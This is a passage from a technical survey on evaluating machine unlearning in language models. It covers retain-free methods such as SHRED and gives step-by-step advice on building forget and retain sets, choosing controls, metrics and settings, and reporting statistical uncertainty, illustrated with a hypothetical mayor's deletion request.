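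Ling and colleagues also had something close to a retrained model for hazardous biology, although WMDP does not provide one. An earlier project had trained two models, one on data with dual-use biology filtered out and one on unfiltered data. On 3,000 harmless questions that followed a WMDP example, RA²'s answers were closest to those of these two models. The comparison is weak evidence because it relies on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, which distorts distances.

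Cheng and colleagues, whose image classifier kept its knowledge of other fish, used a more direct method. It first raises the loss on the forget set while protecting the less related examples, then adjusts its updates to limit damage to the closely related ones. RA² does not need a list of related examples.

### Methods without a retain corpus

Some researchers try to avoid using a retain corpus. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* points out that unlearning usually starts with an unwanted answer from a deployed model, when nobody has a forget or retain corpus ready. *CURaTE* (2026) argues that collecting and training on a retain corpus takes too long for a service that handles requests in real time. It counts 6,594 retain examples across the four benchmarks it uses, from 150 in the smallest to 3,800 in TOFU.

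Plain gradient ascent uses no retain corpus either, but it does severe damage. SHRED, the method by Hu and colleagues, tries to prevent this by finding material to keep inside the forget corpus:

1. Run the original model over each forget document and record the probability it gives to every word-piece.
2. Mark the least probable ones as positions to forget. These tend to be names, dates and technical terms. Skip the opening of the document, where probabilities are low only because the model has little context.
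3. At the marked positions, remove the real word-piece from the original model's predictions and rescale the rest. If paraphrases must go too, also remove the other likely continuations.
4. At all other positions, keep the original predictions as they are.
5. Train the model to match these targets.

The loss is

$$\sum_{x\in D_f}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\Vert\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

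where $q_t$ is the target at position $t$, $p_{\theta'}$ is the prediction of the model in training, and KL measures how far the two differ. In practice, SHRED compares only the most probable word-pieces. The unmarked positions do the work of a retain corpus, but what they preserve is mostly punctuation, grammar and common phrases. They contain no facts about neighbouring subjects unless the forget documents happen to mention some.

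SHRED's results fit this limit. On MUSE News, it reduced copying to about the retrained model's level (0.202 against 0.208), but its score on retain questions fell from 0.552 to 0.389, compared with 0.550 for the retrained model. On MUSE Books, its retain score fell from 0.669 to 0.519. SimNPO, which trained on a retain corpus, scored slightly lower at 0.512, so having such a corpus did not guarantee better protection.

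Hu and colleagues report that SHRED, which uses no retain corpus, balances forgetting and general ability better than earlier methods on all four benchmarks they used. On RWKU, however, a rival trained with a retain corpus does slightly better on both in their main table. It scores 26.5 against SHRED's 27.7 for remaining target knowledge, where lower is better, and 58.2 against 56.5 for general ability. The general ability score combines tests of broad knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and fluency but leaves out RWKU's neighbour questions. It therefore doesn't measure how much SHRED damages the model's knowledge of people close to the target, where a method without a retain corpus has the least to guide it.

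## How to build and report a representative forget and retain set

Published advice on building unlearning tests is scattered. Thaker and colleagues include recommendations on test questions in their critique of benchmarks, and Xu and colleagues list what a report on unlearning should contain. Neither sets out steps to follow in order, but their advice can be combined with the experiments on individual choices to produce such a sequence.

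In a hypothetical example, Ines Varga, a former mayor of a small town, writes to a company asking it to make its model stop revealing details of her family, health and finances. Staff collect 200 candidate facts about her from her letter, old news articles and the model's answers.

### State the request and what should survive it

An unlearning request can concern documents, facts or an ability. If a newspaper wants its articles removed, the model may keep facts that other sources also report. Varga wants certain facts removed, whatever their source. If the request is to remove an ability, such as helping with cyberattacks, experts need to decide which knowledge is harmless. Both Thaker and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues would use "unlearning" only for the removal of particular training data.

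The tester also has to state who might try to recover the knowledge. Thaker and colleagues suggest specifying whether people ask ordinary questions or construct attacks, whether they can download the weights, how many queries the service allows, and whether anyone has a copy of the model from before unlearning. Testing under strict assumptions exposes more leaks but may lead the tester to reject a method that is good enough for a hosted service. Lenient assumptions make testing easier, but the results stop applying if the weights become public.

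If two people sort the same facts differently, the request is still too vague. In Varga's case, staff drop 30 duplicates, and two reviewers sort the other 170 facts. They agree that 110 should go and that 45, about her time in office, should stay. They disagree about 15, such as the illness that led her to resign. Varga and the company settle these one by one, which gives 120 facts to remove and 50 to keep. Xu and colleagues warn that leaving out the disputed facts, though easier, hides the conflict.

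### Sample from the requests expected in use

A company that wants to know how a method will handle future deletion requests needs to test it on a sample of requests. Drawing records at random from the training data takes little effort and prevents the tester from favouring easy cases, but the records people ask to delete aren't a random sample. Past requests are closer to real use, though a company may have few of them and future ones may differ. Deliberately hard requests show where a method fails but not how often it will fail in practice.

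One compromise is to sample each kind of request separately and weight the results by how common each kind is:

$$L=\sum_s w_s L_s$$

Here $L_s$ is the leak rate for requests of kind $s$, and $w_s$ is that kind's share of all requests. Suppose private individuals make 70% of requests, publishers 20% and celebrities 10%, and the leak rates are 20%, 5% and 5%. The weighted rate is 15.5%, whereas a plain average of the three rates is 10%. The report should also give the worst rate, because an average can hide a small group with much higher leakage, such as the people with rare area codes in the Enron emails.

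A sample is unrepresentative if the people who make most of the requests hardly appear in it. Xu and colleagues add that if requests arrive one after another, comparisons should fix their order and overlap, and testers should recheck earlier targets after later updates.

The same reasoning applies to the questions within a request. Varga's company estimates from its logs that about 60% of questions about local politicians name the person, 25% describe the person without naming them, and 15% ask for a list or summary that might include them. The forget questions follow these proportions.

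### Check what the original model knows

A tester can keep every fact in the request or only those the model knows. The full list is more realistic, but unknown facts make the forgetting score hard to interpret, and training on them may damage other knowledge. The tester should therefore build the main test from known facts and run the full list separately.

A model can answer a question correctly by guessing, for example that a mayor is married. Varga's company therefore asks the model about each fact five times in different words, then asks the same questions about an invented mayor. It counts a fact as known if the model answers correctly at least four times and doesn't give the same answer about the invented mayor. The model meets this standard for 90 of the 120 facts to remove and 40 of the 50 to keep.

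The 30 unknown private facts are still useful as a control. If an attack seems to extract them from the unlearned model, the attack is probably supplying the answers itself. Xu and colleagues recommend such controls for recovery attacks.

If the original model scores low on the forget questions, this step has failed, as it did for Phi-3 on RWKU. The company should measure this baseline with new answers, because the model will have answered some questions correctly by luck in the first check.

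### Separate the corpora from the questions

Forget questions can reword facts from the forget corpus or cover other facts about the same subject. Rewording is enough when the unlearning request lists particular facts. If the request is to remove a whole subject, questions about other facts are a better fit, and they also show what happens to private facts that nobody thought to list.

Reusing the training examples as test questions is riskier than either. In one case reported by Chew and colleagues, a model that handles images and text looked better at both forgetting and retaining on its training examples than on new ones. The gap was larger when the question showed the subject in a picture than when it named the subject in text. Chew and colleagues accept that testing on the training examples may be enough for an exact string such as a password. Thaker and colleagues found papers that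 trained and tested on the same part of the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, even though it has a separate test set.

Linked facts should stay on the same side of the split, because a model might infer one from another. Varga's 90 known private facts fall into 60 groups, one of which contains her daughter's name, school and birthday. The company assigns whole groups, putting 60 facts in the forget corpus and leaving 30 out. After testing, it can run the chosen method on all 90.

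A retain score above the original model's is a warning sign, because unlearning isn't supposed to teach the model anything. Testing on new questions doesn't prevent this, since a model can still learn the format of the answers. Chew and colleagues ranked nine methods by the average retain score minus the average forget score, both on new questions. The table shows the top three for the model LLaVA. KL Min is gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain corpus. The last column shows the difference with each of the six retain scores capped at the original model's level.

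| | Forget score | Retain score | Difference | Difference after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6 | 56.8 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| Gradient difference | 1.7 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 49.3 |
| Refusal training | 36.6 | 71.0 | 34.4 | 19.1 |
| KL Min | 23.6 | 57.6 | 34.0 | 32.4 |

Refusal training narrowly beat KL Min, but only because the model had improved on some types of questions. Its retain score on fill-in-the-blank questions about images, for example, rose from 40 to 88. With capping, refusal training trails KL Min by 13 points.

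### Write near, mixed and distant retain questions

Distant retain questions, such as those in MMLU, are ready-made and make results easy to compare between papers. Near questions reveal damage that distant ones miss, but researchers have to write them and decide which facts are near. Mixed questions expose methods that only recognise and block the target, but they can also confuse a model that has unlearned nothing.

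Varga's company writes all three kinds. One near question is who succeeded her as mayor. Other near questions have the same form as the forget questions but are about other people, such as one about the birthday of another town's mayor. A mixed question combines who succeeded Varga with where her daughter went to school.

The three scores should be reported separately so that a steady score on distant questions doesn't hide damage near the target. Questions near the target are useless for measuring that damage if the original model couldn't answer them.

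Thaker and colleagues also recommend using several question formats, at least one of which appears only in a held-back set. They cite earlier work which found that Eldan and Russinovich's model, trained on passages of text to forget Harry Potter, still answered multiple-choice questions about the series accurately.

### Vary size and difficulty, and hold some sets back

A single forget set can't show whether a method works on a larger or harder one. A tester can use random sets for the main result, since they give an estimate of typical performance. To find and explain failures, the tester can use sets sorted by how strongly the model has memorized the facts, or by how closely those facts relate to ones it should retain. If the unchanged model already scores well, the set is too easy.

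The number of updates should stay the same when the size of the forget set changes. Varga's company writes three passages for each fact and tries forget corpora of 15, 30 and 60 facts, which contain 45, 90 and 180 passages. The method makes 20, 10 and 5 passes over these corpora respectively, so it processes 900 passages each time.

Held-back questions guard against choosing settings that happen to suit the test. Dorna and colleagues argue that tuning an unlearning method on the forget set is legitimate, because a developer wants those particular facts gone. This is right for a company handling a single request. But tuning on one request doesn't show how well the settings will work on the next, so a paper that recommends a method should hold back whole requests, with their own corpora and questions. If scores are much worse on the held-back questions than on the development questions, the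 tester has fitted the method to the test.

Varga's final sets look like this:

| Set | Contents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Forget corpus | 60 private facts, three passages each | 180 |
| Forget questions for development | The same 60 facts in two new wordings | 120 |
| Held-back forget questions | The other 30 private facts in four formats | 120 |
| Never-learned facts | One question about each | 30 |
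| Retain corpus | 15 facts about her public career, three passages each, and 135 passages about other people | 180 |
| Near retain questions | 25 other facts about her career and 75 about her colleagues and town | 100 |
| Mixed prompts | 50 pairs of a private and a public fact, in both orders | 100 |
| Distant retain questions | General knowledge | 100 |

Half of each group of retain questions also stays closed until the company has chosen its settings.

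### Controls that every report needs

Five controls rule out most of the false conclusions that forget and retain sets can produce.

| Control | How to run it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Ask it every question, including altered and mixed ones | Questions that were already too hard before unlearning |
| Retrained model | Train without the forget corpus, several times if possible | The score that a model without the data should get |
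| Name filter | Block prompts and answers that contain the target's name | Questions that a text search can sort |
| Random subset | Unlearn from a random tenth of the forget corpus | Questions that can't distinguish removing each fact from suppressing the subject |
| Equal updates | Keep passages times passes constant between corpora | Differences that come from the amount of training |

Testing the original model as a control matters most when a tester changes the questions. Thaker and colleagues included this control when they altered MMLU's wrong answers, but BLUR lacks it for joined questions.

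Thaker and colleagues recommend testing on facts added by fine-tuning, because it is then practical to retrain a model without them for comparison. They also recommend checking whether an attacker can detect that the model was trained on the forget corpus. Varga's company can't retrain its model, but it could fine-tune two copies on facts about an invented mayor, leaving the private facts out of one copy. That copy would serve as the retrained model. The company could then use each method to unlearn the private facts from the other copy and measure how much the two copies still differ. This test wouldn't show how the methods handle facts learned in pretraining.

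A good result from the random subset is harder to interpret. For Varga, a random tenth is 6 facts, or 18 passages, so each passage must be used 50 times to reach a total of 900. If the model then also stops answering questions about the other 54 facts, it may have lost the ability to answer anything about her. The near retain questions test for this.

### Whether the metrics can be trusted

Even a well-built set of questions can lead to the wrong conclusion if the metric is poor. Dorna and colleagues first checked how well twelve metrics separated models trained with and without the target facts in TOFU. They varied the format of the training text, the learning rate and the length of training, so a metric had to work across different kinds of training to do well.

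They then tested robustness on about 400 unlearned models, leaving out those that had lost more than 20% of their general ability or that the metric didn't rate as unlearned. One test reduced the precision of the weights to four bits, which adds no information about the authors. If $m$ is the knowledge that a metric reports, the score for this test is

$$Q=\min\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\,1\right)$$

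A low score means that knowledge seemed to return after the change, so the metric had probably missed it. The other test trained the unlearned and retrained models for one pass on the forget corpus:

$$R=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{rise in } m \text{ for the retrained model}}{\text{rise in } m \text{ for the unlearned model}},\,1\right)$$

A score of 0.5 means the unlearned model's measured knowledge rose twice as much as that of a model learning the facts for the first time. The table shows six of the twelve metrics.

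| Metric | Separates models with and without the facts | Lower precision | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership attack based on loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength had the best combined score. It measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. For a 20-token answer, extraction strength is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8 if the model needs the first 4 tokens, and 0.25 if it needs the first 15.

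Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) had already chosen extraction strength by a different method in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*. They checked whether each metric's scores before and after an attack were correlated, using four kinds of attack on two models. The agreement is encouraging, though both teams used TOFU. Extraction strength also requires an exact match, so it can miss a model that reveals Varga's illness in different words. The truth ratio detects trained knowledge slightly better but often misses knowledge that returns quickly. Using two metrics with different weaknesses is safer than relying on the one with the best average score.

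### Choosing each method's settings by a retain score

Unlearning methods all have settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the retain loss. When every method is given the same settings, the choice of settings can determine which method performs best. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL Min at two shared learning rates. At 0.00001, RMU clearly outperformed KL Min, which seemed to do nothing, but at 0.00005, KL Min outperformed RMU by a wide margin. They recommend tuning each method separately.

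The search then needs a rule for choosing the winner, and that rule can decide the ranking too. In this invented example, two methods become more aggressive from one row to the next:

| General ability kept | Facts leaked by method A | Facts leaked by method B |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 78% | 8% | 22% |

Method B is better if the model must keep 98% of its general ability, and method A is better if 78% is enough. A paper that reports only one row will recommend one method without showing that the other is better at a different level of retained ability.

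Koh and colleagues (April 2026) tuned eight methods so that each model scored about 35% on MMLU after unlearning WMDP. This prevents a method from ranking higher on forgetting just because it does more general damage. But the original model scored 45%, and guessing gives 25%, so every model had lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Few companies would release such a model, and the methods could rank differently if they were tuned to score 43% on MMLU.

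The match was also approximate. MMLU scores ranged from 34.3% to 36.2%, a wider gap than some of the differences in forgetting. For example, Koh and colleagues' method scored 36.5% on the biology exam and NPO scored 37.3%, a difference of 11 questions out of 1,273. Matching average MMLU scores also doesn't equalise losses in subjects near the target, such as virology.

One rule for choosing settings on TOFU multiplies a measure of poor forgetting by the percentage of general ability lost, and picks the lowest product. This rule can fail when general ability rises. On Llama-2-7B, a method that unlearns only named entities got the best product on the 10% split because general ability had risen by 2%. Koh and colleagues point out that the method had clearly failed to forget, with a forget quality of about 0.000002.

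Dorna and colleagues chose settings based on both forgetting and general ability. They left privacy out because measuring it requires a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have. The search therefore favoured over-forgetting, which the privacy part of the final ranking then penalised. Gradient difference, which came last, might have done better with gentler settings.

Wang, Han and colleagues equalise retention after unlearning instead. They mix the weights of the original model, $\theta_o$, with those of the unlearned model, $\theta_u$:

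$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o+\alpha\,\theta_u$$

Lowering the mixing weight $\alpha$ restores general ability along with some of the target knowledge. The procedure adjusts $\alpha$ until each model's retention is close to the original's, then compares how much target knowledge remains. In the paper's example, gradient ascent removed more target knowledge than NPO but also did more damage to general ability. Once mixing had brought retention to a similar level, NPO performed better. The procedure avoids a new search for every retention level, but it compares mixtures that developers may not intend to release. Dorna and colleagues also object that it uses extraction strength as its only metric, and so ignores privacy and whether the model still writes fluently about the target.

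*GRU* (2025) applies this procedure at three levels, keeping 85%, 90% and 95% of retention, which is more informative than using a single level. Measuring retention with near questions as well as distant ones would improve it further. Yüce and colleagues fix one group of settings for each combination of benchmark, model and method before the final runs, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards. They also score forgetting and damage relative to the original model.

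### How much the numbers can show

A method that leaks no facts in a small test may still leak many in use. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no leaks in $n$ independent facts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at one-sided 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Facts tested without a leak | True leak rate could be as high as |
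|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

With SUITE's own training set, JensUn leaked none of the 25 Challenger facts and gradient difference leaked one. The upper confidence limits on their leak rates are about 11% and 18%, so this difference is weak evidence that JensUn leaks less. These limits apply only if the 25 facts are like a random sample from a larger group. If the request covered only those 25, there would be no other facts to estimate.

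Rewording a question makes a leak easier to find but does not increase the number of facts tested. Varga's held-back set has 120 questions about 30 facts, so if no leaks are found, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of facts that leak is 9.5%. Treating the questions as independent would give 2.5%, which is far too low. Even 9.5% may be too low, because linked facts tend to survive unlearning or disappear together.

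Retain scores are uncertain too. A model that answers 80 of 100 near questions correctly has a 95% range of about 72% to 88%. Two methods that answered the same questions can be compared more precisely by counting the questions on which they differ. Suppose that only method A is right on 12 questions and only method B on 5. A leads by seven points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{12+5-(12-5)^2/100}}{100}\approx 0.04$$

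or four points. The 95% range for the lead runs from about −1 to 15 points, so B could still be slightly better.

None of these ranges accounts for uncertainty from the choice of forget set. To measure that, the tester has to repeat the whole experiment with several sets. Suppose that Varga's company splits the 90 private facts in five different ways and finds leak rates of 4%, 8%, 8%, 12% and 20% on the facts left out of training. The mean is 10.4% and the standard deviation is 6.1 points. If the splits were independent, the 95% range for the mean would be about 3% to 18%, but the splits share many facts, so the true uncertainty is larger. A report should give all five results and compare methods on the same five splits.

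### Shared benchmarks or sets made for each request

Researchers need fixed benchmarks to compare methods across papers. If every team wrote its own questions, a better score might only come from an easier test, and a team could keep rewriting its questions until its method scored best. Sharing a benchmark also helps people find its faults. The name filter's success on TOFU was informative because so many papers had relied on it.

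But a fixed benchmark represents only the requests its designers had in mind. A company that wants to know whether its model still reveals Varga's illness can't find out from questions about invented authors. Developers can also fit their methods to the benchmark's questions, sometimes unintentionally, as with the classifier that learned to recognise the wording of WMDP's test software.

The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. A shared benchmark is better for choosing which methods to investigate, and a set made for the request is better for deciding whether to release a particular model. These aims conflict when a paper claims that a method works in general, because that claim needs both comparable results and varied requests. Instead of sharing the questions, researchers could publish the sampling rule, the prompts that generate questions, the checks and the random seeds,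 which other teams would apply to new requests. The tests would still differ in difficulty, so every team would need to run the same few reference methods alongside its own.

Made-to-order sets also need protection against convenient choices. Xu and colleagues recommend declaring the pass marks before testing. In their scheme, a model passes only if

$$V\le\epsilon,\qquad Q\ge\eta,\qquad D\le\kappa$$

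where $V$ is the remaining target knowledge, $Q$ is general ability and $D$ is the change in knowledge that should have stayed the same. The first condition must hold for every way of reaching the target knowledge that the request covers, and for every kind of attack that the tester declared. They also want reports to distinguish a failed test from one that nobody ran. Varga's company might test direct questions and skip summaries of news articles, and then it could report no leaks only for direct questions.
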